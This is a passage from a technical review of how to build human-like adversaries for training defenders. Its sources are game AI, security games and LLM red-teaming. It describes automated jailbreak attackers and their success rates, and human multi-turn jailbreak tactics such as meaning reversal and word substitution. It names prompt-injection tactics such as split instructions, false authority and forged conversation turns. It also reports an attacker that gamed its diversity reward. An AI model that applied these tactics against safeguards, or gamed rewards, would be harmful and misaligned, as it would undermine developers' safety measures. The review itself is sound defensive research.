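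The logs also leave out choices that had no effect, such as an order to a Pokémon that stayed asleep. The team filled these gaps with a small clone's predictions, some of which were poor. Better predictions made a 15-million-parameter clone much stronger but had no visible effect on the offline reinforcement learning models, which could already ignore bad choices. This suggests that offline reinforcement learning is the safer option when the records are messy.

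In tests against other programs, the models trained with offline reinforcement learning also won clearly more often than clones of similar design. Grigsby and colleagues then entered several models in ranked battles against people, from December 2024 to March 2025. The small clone, trained before the researchers improved the missing choices, won 140 of its 378 battles (37%), even though the site tries to match players with opponents of similar strength. The largest model trained only on human battles by offline reinforcement learning played at roughly the level of an intermediate player, with an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen player, depending on which of four versions of the game was used.

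Improving the model further required data from battles between programs, which supplied about four fifths of the final model's training examples. Human battles supplied the rest. The final model's estimated chance of winning was 64% to 80%, which put it in the top tenth of active players. The researchers deliberately gave most of the programs strange teams so that the model wouldn't confuse them with people. When they tried realistic teams instead, the model got better at beating its earlier self but improved only inconsistently against humans, and seemed to play humans as if they were copies of itself.

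Compounding error was still visible. In long battles the models sometimes started making senseless choices, especially against rare teams or unusual strategies. Against humans, 2% to 5% of their choices were illegal, and nearly all of these came in runs, after a model was losing or had received incomplete information. The logs contain no illegal choices, because the website doesn't offer them, so the models had no examples of how a battle continues after one.

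The models' style was more convincing than that of a hand-written program the team also entered, which human players correctly accused of being a bot because its moves lacked variety and it didn't plan ahead. Grigsby and colleagues judged the trained models' play human-like, apart from its speed. But the models never conceded, and they kept playing in hopeless positions because the reward included a little credit for staying healthy. Offline reinforcement learning also filters out the mistakes that ordinary players make. It suits training a defender that will face strong opponents, provided the log reliably records who won. If the defender will face a cross-section of the people in the log, a clone with enough context is likely to resemble them more closely.

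### Copying attackers who write

Cloning a human red-teamer is technically easy. *RedCoder* (2025), which trains an attacker against models that write code, splits each conversation into pairs, with the conversation so far as input and the attacker's next message as output. *ChatBench* (2025) does much the same with conversations from real people, although they were ordinary users answering exam questions with a chatbot's help. A conversation with *k* user messages gives *k* + 1 examples, and the extra one teaches the model when the user stops and settles on an answer. In red-team transcripts, this example could teach the adversary when people give up.

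These conversations are short, so errors have less time to compound than in a Pokémon battle. The harder problem is finding enough human transcripts, and several research teams have used generated text instead. An automated process generated the conversations for *RedCoder*. *RedTWIZ* (2025) clones a prompted Llama model and then improves the clone with offline reinforcement learning. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) starts from about 2,000 examples generated from known jailbreak strategies. Such data can include human tactics second-hand, but it will mostly lack the habits of the people who used them.

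Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) provide one of the clearest comparisons with prompted attackers in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 397 curated red-teaming conversations, each with written reasoning about how to approach the target. This made the model less reluctant to attack and taught it to plan before each message. The attacker then practised on a much smaller Llama model. At each turn it tried four different messages, a filter removed off-topic ones, and a classifier checked whether the target had given a harmful answer.

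The team tested the finished attacker, DialTree, with 200 harmful requests on each of twelve target models and allowed it five turns per conversation. It got a harmful answer for 81.5% of the requests on average. PAIR, which prompts an ordinary language model to write an attack and refine it using the target's replies, averaged about 18%, and TAP, an extension of PAIR, averaged about 22%. On Claude 4 Sonnet, DialTree scored 71%, PAIR 2.5% and TAP 4%.

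Most of that gap can't be attributed to imitation, because the 81.5% comes after reinforcement learning, and DialTree can build up to its request over several messages, whereas PAIR and TAP look for a single message that works. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged about 37%. Reinforcement learning can also outperform prompting without using any transcripts. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), it raised an attacker's average success rate from 20.9% to 37.8% on kinds of goal that were absent from the attacker's training. The successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the same model with only a prompt.

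*Jailbreak-R1* has better evidence about imitation. Asking a prompted attacker to think before writing didn't make its attacks more successful, but it helped a great deal once the model had been fine-tuned on examples. Human transcripts rarely contain that kind of reasoning, so a team that wants it has to ask red-teamers to explain their choices as they work or have a model invent explanations afterwards. An invented explanation may have little to do with why the person chose that message.

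To measure what human transcripts add, a team would have to build three attackers from the same base model: one with only a prompt, one fine-tuned on human transcripts, and one fine-tuned on the same number of generated conversations. Each would get the same number of attempts against the same defenders, before any reinforcement learning. None of the experiments above makes that comparison, so the evidence for cloning human attackers in language still comes mostly from games.

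## Making the adversary stronger while keeping it human-like

A clone stays the same while the defender improves, so the defender soon has little left to learn from beating it. A clone is also often weaker than the people it copies, even when they are all about equally skilled. For example, each version of the chess program Maia was cloned from about 10 million games between players of similar rating. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the version cloned from players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below that level, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

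Reinforcement learning can make the adversary stronger but also less like a person, even if it starts as a clone of human players. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a clone on more than 150,000 human games of the board game Diplomacy, then improved it by self-play. According to Jacob and colleagues, cooperation between the players broke down during self-play.

Human-anchored training uses the clone throughout. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from what the clone would do.

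### The penalty and its effect

Let τ (tau) be the cloned policy, which stays fixed and serves as the anchor. The adversary's policy, π, then has two goals:

maximise over π: average reward − λ × KL(π‖τ)

The number λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from the clone. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(π‖τ) = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

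The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when the adversary often does things that people rarely do. If the adversary always takes one particular action, the divergence is about 0.36 when people take that action 70% of the time and about 3 when they take it 5% of the time.

For a single decision, the best policy has a simple form. Let Q(a) be the average reward for action *a*. Moving a little probability onto *a* changes the objective at a rate of Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)), apart from a constant that is the same for every action. If this rate were higher for one action than for another, the adversary could do better by shifting probability towards it. At the best policy the rates must therefore be equal, which gives:

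π(a) is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose the recorded attackers had three tactics. They made a plain request 70% of the time, falsely claimed authority 25% of the time, and split an instruction across two documents 5% of the time. Against the current defender, the plain request never works, the false claim works half the time and the split instruction always works, so τ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and Q = (0, 0.5, 1). The formula gives these policies:

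| Policy | Plain request | False authority | Split instruction | Average success | KL from clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 70% | 25% | 5% | 18% | 0 |
| λ = 5 | 67% | 27% | 6% | 19% | 0.002 |
| λ = 0.5 | 40% | 39% | 21% | 41% | 0.25 |
| λ = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 98% | 2.8 |

At λ = 5, the adversary is almost indistinguishable from the clone. At λ = 0.5, it succeeds more than twice as often as the clone while still using all three tactics. At λ = 0.1, it nearly always succeeds, but the defender faces almost nothing but split instructions and gets little practice against the tactics that people used most.

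In a long game, Q(a) depends on what everyone does afterwards, so the adversary can't work out its policy in a single step. It has to estimate Q by looking ahead or playing many games, and its policy changes as the estimates improve. For a language model, each message is a series of word choices, and the penalty adds up over all of them.

### Choosing λ

λ is measured in the same units as the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, λ must also be ten times larger to have the same effect, so a value that worked in one game says little about another. Jacob and colleagues proved that, after enough computation, their method keeps the divergence below about D/λ, where D is the largest possible reward. This is a loose limit. In the example above, D is 1, so at λ = 0.1 the theorem allows a divergence of 10, while the actual figure is 2.8.

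The practical approach is to try several values of λ and measure how often the adversary's most probable action matches what a person did in held-out records, and how often the adversary wins. Jacob and colleagues did this in chess by adding a look-ahead search to Maia, with a setting that, like λ, controls how closely the search follows the clone. With a moderate setting, accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Results in Go were similar, and across the two games the search with some settings beat the clone in more than 90% of games while also predicting human moves better. Up to a point, making the adversary stronger also made it more realistic, presumably because the search removed blunders that the people hadn't made. When the search followed the clone too loosely, accuracy fell below the clone's.

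The best setting was also looser for players rated 1900 to 1999 than for those rated around 1100 or 1500, which fits the idea that better players plan further ahead. A team can therefore use a range of values to produce opponents of different strength from a single clone. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, by training one network that takes λ as an input. Paired with itself, the network averaged 21.8 points at λ = 10 and 22.7 at λ = 1, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.

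A range of λ values covers differences in skill much better than differences in taste. Every policy in the table starts from the same 70% preference for plain requests and moves towards whatever works best. No value of λ produces an attacker who likes false claims of authority whether or not they work. Representing that person would require a different anchor, perhaps a clone conditioned on the identity of the person it imitates.

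One reasonable target for an adversary is the success rate of the recorded humans. If the defender they attacked is still available, a team can lower λ until the adversary beats that defender about as often as the humans did. The team can then lower λ further to represent more skilled attackers than those recorded, checking each time how well the adversary still matches held-out human actions.

### Evidence from Diplomacy

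Diplomacy has been the main testing ground for these methods. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, they write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, but they can still order a unit to support another player's move. Players usually need such help to advance, although only one can win.

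Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% of the points over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, an agent as good as its opponents averages one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, and one SearchBot scored 1.1% against six copies of DORA. Even when two versions of DORA differed only in their random starting point, a single copy of one scored just 7.5% or 3.2% against six copies of the other.

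DORA had evidently learned conventions that worked only among its own copies. This matters less for an adversary in a two-player contest, because it doesn't need its opponent's help. DORA was very strong in the two-player game. The seven-player results are better evidence about realism, because they show how far self-play can end up from human habits. Jacob and colleagues measured this directly and found that DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave. A related agent, which started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human network to propose moves during training, predicted 37.8%. That agent had scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, so doing well among human-like players didn't require playing much like them.

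Jacob and colleagues then tested a search with the KL penalty, which chooses its orders in four steps:

1. The clone proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The program simulates the turn many times, with each simulated player choosing from its own list, and a network trained on human games estimates the value of each resulting position.
3. After each simulation, the program updates its estimate of how well every option would have done against the other players' choices, and adjusts each player's probabilities to favour options that score well without straying far from the clone.
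4. At the end, the program averages the probabilities from all the simulations and picks its orders accordingly.

The team checked the search's predictions on 226 held-out human games and played 700 games with each version against six copies of the clone. At λ = 0.1, the search predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it was less accurate than the clone, but it beat the same kind of search without a penalty by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy. A small penalty therefore improved both realism and strength, at least against clones of human players.

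The penalty in those experiments applied only while the program was choosing a move. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used it during self-play. In each simulation, every player drew its own λ from a set of values, so the agent learned to judge positions in games that mixed stronger players with more typically human ones. The team trained two versions of the agent, called Diplodocus, with different sets of λ values.

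They entered both in a tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had six people and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. DORA also took part, as did BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the clone.

| Agent | Opponents during training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
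| Diplodocus-High | anchored players, λ = 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | anchored players, λ = 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | the clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | copies of itself, with no human data | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard error on the top three scores was about four percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that these results are too uncertain to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot was wider in a larger set of games between programs, where the two Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. DORA's poor result against people is much less likely to be due to luck.

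After the first turn, both Diplodocus versions played with λ = 0.0001, so the anchor barely restricted their own moves. The anchor mainly gave them realistic opponents to learn from and plan against. A defender trained against anchored adversaries would be in a similar position, so Diplodocus's success is encouraging for that approach, though not conclusive, because Diplomacy, like Overcooked, rewards cooperation.

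The same experiments measured how human-like the agents stayed during training. On about 630 held-out games, agents without an anchor became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, including one that started from a clone. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while its accuracy stayed high.

### Half an hour of human driving

An anchor can be trained on very little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cloned a driving policy from 200 nine-second clips of people driving, 30 minutes in total. They then trained a new policy by self-play in a simulator, with the clone as its anchor and λ = 0.075. The new policy gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one for crashing or leaving the road. It trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving.

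The test used 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user followed a path recorded from real traffic. The anchored policy, which used 30 minutes of human driving, caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for a policy trained in the same way without an anchor. Using 30 hours of human driving instead brought no improvement (0.8%). An imitation model trained on the same 30 minutes caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes, so the anchored policy's success with so little data can't be explained by the driving being easy to copy.

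The anchor reached its destination without an accident in only 37% of the test scenes, while the policy trained with it did so in 97%. The policy evidently learned to drive safely through trial and error, and the anchor influenced its style. Without the anchor, the policy reached its destinations just as reliably, but it drove much faster and moved steadily further from the clone's behaviour throughout training.

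Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) also found in *SPACeR* that a weak anchor can be good enough. Their smallest reference model scored 0.64 on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, and the agents anchored to it scored 0.73. They used their best agents as traffic for testing 38 other driving programs, which is close to an adversary's job.

These results may not carry over fully to attackers. Most drivers want to avoid one another and follow the same rules, so half an hour of driving may cover much of what they do. Recorded attackers use many more tactics, and a small sample would miss most of the rare ones. The recorded road users also couldn't react to the policy, and Cornelisse and colleagues don't establish how well it would do among live drivers.

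### Tactics the anchor keeps out

If the clone gives an action zero probability, the formula does too, however large the reward. An adversary anchored this way can use recorded tactics more often and in better places, but it can't add a tactic to which the clone gives zero probability. The Diplomacy search was even more limited, because it evaluated at most 30 of the clone's candidate actions for each player.

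Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, so the limit is usually softer in practice. Suppose every recorded tactic always fails against the current defender, while a new tactic always succeeds but the clone has only a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it. The best anchored policy uses the new tactic about 2% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.05. But these figures assume the adversary has already learned that the tactic works. An adversary that starts out like the clone and learns by trial and error would need about a million attempts, on average, to try it once.

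It's less clear how much this restricts a language model. The clone assigns probabilities to words, so it may give a reasonable probability to an unfamiliar tactic expressed in familiar words, especially if it started as a general-purpose model trained on text about many kinds of deception. The anchor still penalizes such a tactic heavily if the recorded attackers wrote nothing like it.

Reversing the divergence relaxes the restriction. Cornelisse and colleagues used KL(τ‖π), which averages over the actions that people take instead of those the policy takes. An action that people never take adds nothing to this sum directly. If an adversary spent half its time on a tactic that people never use and otherwise behaved like the clone, KL(τ‖π) would be log 2, or about 0.7, whereas KL(π‖τ) would be infinite. KL(τ‖π) mainly penalises the adversary for abandoning things that people do. Jacob and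 colleagues used one direction for chess and Go and the other for Diplomacy, and didn't find the choice critical, but they were looking for strong, human-like play rather than new tactics.

Attacks on DORA in the two-player game give some evidence of how much a fixed repertoire weakens an adversary. Bakhtin and colleagues trained programs only to beat a frozen copy of DORA. One program could consider only moves suggested by DORA's own network, and it won 66% of its games. Another could also discover new moves by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and keeping the changes that scored better, and it won 90.5%. DORA's repertoire came from self-play, not human records, so the gap may be a different size for an adversary anchored to human play, but that adversary could also miss weaknesses if it were confined to its anchor's suggestions.

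## Checking realism against hand-designed adversaries

One of three ways to test whether an adversary is realistic is to measure how well it predicts held-out human moves, as Jacob and colleagues did to compare settings of λ. This test isn't the most informative of the three for training a defender.

### Three tests of realism

The prediction test presents the adversary with situations from held-out records and compares its choices with what people did. It takes little extra work because the people have already played. But its score is an average over the recorded situations, so it is a weak measure of how well the adversary matches people on rare choices or in the new situations that a new defender will create.

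Researchers apply the resemblance test to whole episodes. They can compare statistics, such as how many messages attackers send before giving up or how often they use each tactic. They can also give experienced red-teamers a mix of unlabelled adversary and human transcripts and ask them to tell the two apart. This can catch faults that are hard to see one move at a time, such as the Pokémon models' habit of never conceding. But a program that replayed the log would pass easily, even though it can't respond to a new defender. Human judges may also rely on spelling and tone, which might not affect whether an attack works.

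In the ranking test, the adversary and live people attack the same set of defenders, and the researchers check whether both sets of attacks rank the defenders in the same order. The test is expensive, and a good result applies only to defenders similar to the ones tested.

Ranking matters most for training because a learning algorithm compares defenders and keeps the changes that improve the score against the adversary. If the adversary is too easy on some kind of defender, training will tend to produce that kind. Suppose again that people make a plain request 70% of the time, falsely claim authority 25% of the time and split an instruction across two documents 5% of the time. A clone nearly matches this, with 74%, 25% and 1%. Defender A fails against every split instruction and blocks everything else. Defender B fails against 2% of plain requests and blocks everything else.

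| Attacker | Success against A | Success against B | Safer defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live people | 5% | 1.4% | B |
| Clone | 1% | 1.5% | A |
| Tactics chosen at random | 33% | 0.7% | B |

The clone predicts people's tactics very well. Its most probable tactic is the one people use 70% of the time, which gives the best accuracy possible without more information. Its average log-probability is −0.79, compared with −0.75 for a perfect copy. But it ranks the wrong defender first, because its one small error is on the only tactic that works on A. Choosing tactics at random gives much worse predictions (33% accuracy and an average log-probability of −1.10) but ranks the defenders correctly. This is partly luck, because random choice overuses the tactic that works on A.

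### The rational attacker

Security games offer the most direct comparison between hand-designed adversaries and models fitted to human behaviour. The defender has a few guards and many targets, and chooses the probability of guarding each one. The attacker studies those probabilities, then picks one target. Los Angeles International Airport has used ARMOR, software based on such a game, to plan its security.

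ARMOR and several later systems assume that the attacker is perfectly rational, as Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, point out. Such an attacker works out the average value of attacking each target *i* and takes the highest:

U(i) = x(i) × P(i) + (1 − x(i)) × R(i)

Here x(i) is the chance that the target has a guard, R(i) is the attacker's reward if the target is unguarded, and P(i) is the negative penalty for getting caught. For a target with a 59% chance of having a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, an attack is worth 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points on average.

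Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with an online game based on the airport's eight terminals. Players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose which of eight gates to open, knowing that three had guards. They saw each gate's reward, penalty and chance of having a guard, and earned or lost one cent per point. The main experiment had seven sets of payoffs and ten defensive plans for each set, and at least 80 people played each combination.

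One set of payoffs shows how the rational model can fail. The plan built for a rational attacker made every gate worth about 1 point, so such an attacker would have no reason to prefer any of them. By convention, the method assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, which here meant opening gate 2, where the defender expected to gain 5.8 points. Only 11% of the players did so. The largest group, 27%, opened an unguarded gate with a certain reward of 1 point, and another 8% opened an unguarded gate where the defender lost 6 points. Across all the players' choices, the defender lost about 0.2 points on average.

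### Attackers who make mistakes

The quantal response model keeps the same values U(i) but assumes that people choose imperfectly. Better options are more likely, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

q(i) = exp(r × U(i)) / the sum of exp(r × U(k)) over all targets k

*r* measures how rational the attacker is. With two targets worth 3 points and 1 point, an attacker with r = 0 chooses each half the time. The attacker picks the 3-point target 75% of the time at r = 0.55 and 82% of the time at r = 0.76, and approaches perfect rationality as *r* grows. The same formula describes a human-anchored adversary whose anchor chooses at random, with 1/λ in place of *r*.

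A designer chooses the form of this model and fits only one number, *r*, to the records. Yang and colleagues estimated *r* as 0.76 from an earlier experiment and 0.55 from a preliminary round of their own, and computed the best defensive plan against each version. They also tested Maximin, which makes the defender's worst-case result as good as possible without assuming anything about what the attacker wants.

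For the payoffs described above, the guard probabilities and human choices in the study's appendix give these average scores for the defender:

| Plan designed for | Score the plan expected | Score against people | Score if everyone chose its worst gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational attacker | 5.8 | −0.2 | −6.0 |
| Quantal response attacker (r = 0.76) | 2.1 | 1.3 | −3.9 |
| Worst case (Maximin) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

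The quantal response plan was too optimistic, but much less so than the rational plan. The quantal response plans did significantly better than Maximin for all seven sets of payoffs and better than the rational plan for six.

The rational and quantal response models always predict the same gate as the most likely choice, and people chose a different one 67% of the time, so the models are equally accurate if only their top prediction is counted. But the rational model puts all its probability on that gate, while the quantal response model spreads it out. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions of choices was 0.76 for the rational model and 0.22 and 0.23 for the quantal response models. Yang and colleagues attribute the better defences to this closer match.

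### An alternative that needs no model of people

After quantal response succeeded, it was still unclear whether fitting a model to people was worthwhile. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed a method called MATCH, which assumes much less. It plans for a rational attacker but limits the damage if the attacker does something else. When the attacker makes a mistake, the defender may lose at most β times what the attacker loses. For example, if β = 1 and the attacker loses 2 points by making a mistake, the defender can lose no more than 2.

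The rational plan in the table breaks this rule badly. An attacker who opens the worst gate instead of the expected one loses almost nothing, while the defender's score falls by nearly 12 points. At β = 0, MATCH gives the same worst-case guarantee as Maximin, and when β is large enough it becomes the rational plan.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response plan on 104 sets of payoffs, in 8,823 games played by 363 people. MATCH did at least as well in more than 90% of the sets, even though the team had tuned the quantal response model carefully and left MATCH's β at 1 throughout. For a while, a hand-designed rule that used no data seemed to be the better choice.

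Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the quantal response model had the right kind of randomness and the wrong idea of what people value. They replaced U(i) with a subjective utility, a weighted sum of what the player sees on the screen:

Û(i) = w₁ × x(i) + w₂ × R(i) + w₃ × P(i)

The model adds the chance of a guard to the reward, where a sound decision rule would multiply them, but people may well use a rule of thumb like this when they have eight gates to compare. From ten games played by 33 people, the team estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. A rise of ten percentage points in the chance of a guard put people off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases, compared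 with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared plans based on the new model with MATCH (β = 1) on 22 sets of payoffs in each of several settings. The whole study involved 547 people and 11,102 games. The table includes only statistically significant wins.

| Attackers | Source of the model's weights | Model better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
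| Online workers, 8 gates | Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | Online workers, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | Online workers, 8 gates | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates | Online workers, 24 gates | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated *r* of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but the rational plan still did worse against them than the new model on all 22 sets. The new model lost most of its advantage over MATCH. This is partly because only 27 experts took part, which makes a significant result harder to get. But the model's average score was higher than MATCH's on only 11 of the 22 sets against the experts, compared with 16 against the online workers, so sample size probably isn't the whole explanation.

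The 24-gate games show the benefit of collecting records in the right setting. The model had the higher average on 14 sets with its old weights, and on 18 after the team refitted it to 388 choices from the larger game. An adversary built from one group's records can still be useful against another group, but it may not be much better than a careful rule that uses no records.

MATCH can also use the recorded data. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the subjective utility and used their own model to choose β, their model beat MATCH on only five sets and lost on three. Most of the useful information in the data was apparently in the subjective utility's three weights, and a robust method could use them nearly as well.

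### When better predictions don't give better defences

These studies used the prediction test to choose between models, in the hope that the better predictor would also produce the better defence. *Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) checked whether it does, comparing ordinary quantal response with the subjective-utility version. In data from the 24-gate games, the model with the smaller maximum error also gave the defender a better score in 91% of comparisons.

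Ford and colleagues then ran a more complicated game, in which the attacker chose a route through a network to one of three targets and the defender placed guards along the connections. After excluding people who didn't finish or who failed attention checks, they had 394 players, each of whom attacked 15 networks. They compared several models this time, and counted how often lower prediction error was strongly associated with a better score for the defender (a correlation below −0.7). This happened in only 22% to 24% of cases, depending on how they measured error.

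The gap between 91% and 23% overstates the difference between the two results. With only two models, the correlation must be +1 or −1, so unrelated numbers would pass half the time, much more often than they would with more models. Even so, a team that chose its network model by prediction error alone would often have chosen badly.

More data of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the models' errors had mostly levelled off with the 33 examples they had. The variety of the data seems to have mattered more. One training set came from games against a Maximin defence, which made many routes equally attractive and gave attackers 50 distinct combinations of reward and risk across the 15 networks. Another set of similar size came from games against a less even defence, which gave them 86, and models trained on it passed the test about twice as often. This compares only two training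 sets, but a plausible explanation is that it is hard to infer what attackers want from their choices when all the options look alike. Records of attacks on a uniformly strong defender could be uninformative for the same reason.

Field tests are harder still. Researchers have applied quantal response models and the subjective-utility version to poaching, where the records are the snares and other signs that rangers find. Rangers find snares only where they patrol, so a model fitted to those records partly learns the rangers' habits. For a prediction test, researchers can send patrols to the places a model marks as risky and count the snares they find. For a ranking test, they would have to run different patrol plans in comparable areas for long enough to see which one protects more animals, and account for poachers who move elsewhere. Laboratory players also know the exact chance that a target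 is guarded and risk a few cents, while a poacher has to guess the chance and may go to prison.

### Human jailbreaks in 2024

The best-known comparison for language models comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and red-teaming to AI developers. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack four defended versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The red-teamers tried to make the models comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most half an hour each, and an attack counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and a language model judged it to be one.

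The automated attackers were six procedures researchers had designed, including PAIR. The table gives the share of requests for which each side got a harmful answer.

| Defence | How it works | Human red-teamers | Best automated attack | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | Disrupts internal activity linked to harmful answers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | Adversarial training on the model's internal activity | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
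| DERTA | Trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | Commercial system related to RR | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for automated attacks on Cygnet come from its developers' paper. They cover only three of the six attacks, and the developers may have used a different system prompt.

Li and colleagues warn that automated success rates are a poor guide to how well a defence resists people, and point out that Cygnet looked safer than RR against automated attacks but was easier for people to break. That would be a failed ranking test, but it rests on the borrowed Cygnet figures. For the other three defences, the six attacks combined gave the same order as the humans did, but were a poor measure of how far apart the defences were. RR and LAT differed by 4 requests out of 240 for the automated attacks and by 57 for the people.

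The red-teamers may have outperformed the automated attacks partly because they could send more than one message. Each automated attack had to succeed in a single message, whereas about 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one. Li and colleagues didn't test people who were limited to one message, so we can't tell how much this mattered. On the other hand, two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal parameters, which the red-teamers never saw.

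The red-teamers also adapted to each defence. In a survey afterwards, some said that asking the model to reverse its meaning had worked well on Cygnet but hardly at all on LAT, so they had found other approaches. RR tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, so red-teamers agreed on substitutes for those words. Testing LAT only with tactics from the Cygnet sessions would have made it look safer than it was.

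After removing sensitive material, the team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. The gap showed that a defence could hold all the automated attackers of the time below a 10% success rate and still fail more than half the time against a person using a chat window for half an hour. Automated attackers that work over several messages have since become much stronger, and GPT-Red has outperformed human red-teamers on at least one set of scenarios, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current attackers.

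### What hand design does well

The rational attacker's failure in the airport game doesn't count against worst-case design, because a rational attacker does what is best for itself, which in those games was not always what was worst for the defender. Maximin, which prepares for the worst attacker, generally had the best worst-case score and the smallest spread between individual players across the seven sets of payoffs, although its average was lower. A clone can't offer a worst-case guarantee, because it attacks only in roughly the ways that people have attacked before.

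Hand-designed adversaries can also be used before anyone has attacked, which helps when a new product has no incident log. MATCH performed well with no data on human behaviour. A formula doesn't reproduce the habits of fifty prolific contest entrants or omit attacks because nobody noticed them. It does depend on its designer's assumptions, for example that an attacker who is indifferent between options will choose the one best for the defender, but these are written down, so other people can find and change them.

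Worst-case design is much harder for language models because nobody can list every message an attacker might send, whereas a computer can check all eight gates. A script of known tricks is still useful for checking that a particular tactic fails.

A designer who can compute the worst case can measure the risk of relying on human records. In the airport example, the quantal response plan earned about 1.5 points a game more than Maximin against the people who played, but it would have lost about 3.7 points more if a different attacker had gone for its weakest gate. That could be a good trade for a shop dealing with petty theft, but probably not for an airport, where a single successful attack could be a disaster.

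## Comparing how many tactics each kind of adversary covers

Nobody has a complete list of the tactics that work against language models, so a team has to estimate an adversary's coverage, which is the share of those tactics it uses. The number of attacks an adversary has produced is a poor measure of its coverage.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives an example from a red-teaming program called ASPIRE. When the program only refined attacks it already had, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only looked for new attacks, it succeeded 40% of the time but found 81 vulnerabilities.

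The missing tactics matter because an attacker needs only one that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with the attacker allowed 150 attempts at each. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, forging a new turn in the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36% of scenarios. The unrestricted attacker had apparently used too few of its attempts on the tactic that worked best.

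### What counts as a different tactic

The several ways of counting tactics can give widely different counts for the same attacks. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's organisers used software to group similar attack descriptions into nearly 1,000 clusters, then condensed those to 27 tactics. The number of clusters depends on how similar two descriptions must be for the software to group them, so cluster counts from different projects can't be compared.

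Alternatively, someone can write a taxonomy of tactics in advance and use it to label every attack. This makes adversaries comparable if the same people or program label all the attacks. But an attack that fits no category will get the nearest label or none.

Another option is to measure how often an adversary can break the same request several times with clearly different attacks, without naming the tactics. However, "clearly different" usually means different wording, which is easy to vary. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the developers of an attacker called RL-Hammer rewarded it for variety, it earned the reward by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant text while using the same tactic as before.

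### Mining tactics from chat logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) shows how to build an adversary from the tricks that ordinary chatbot users try. The researchers extracted the tactics in five steps:

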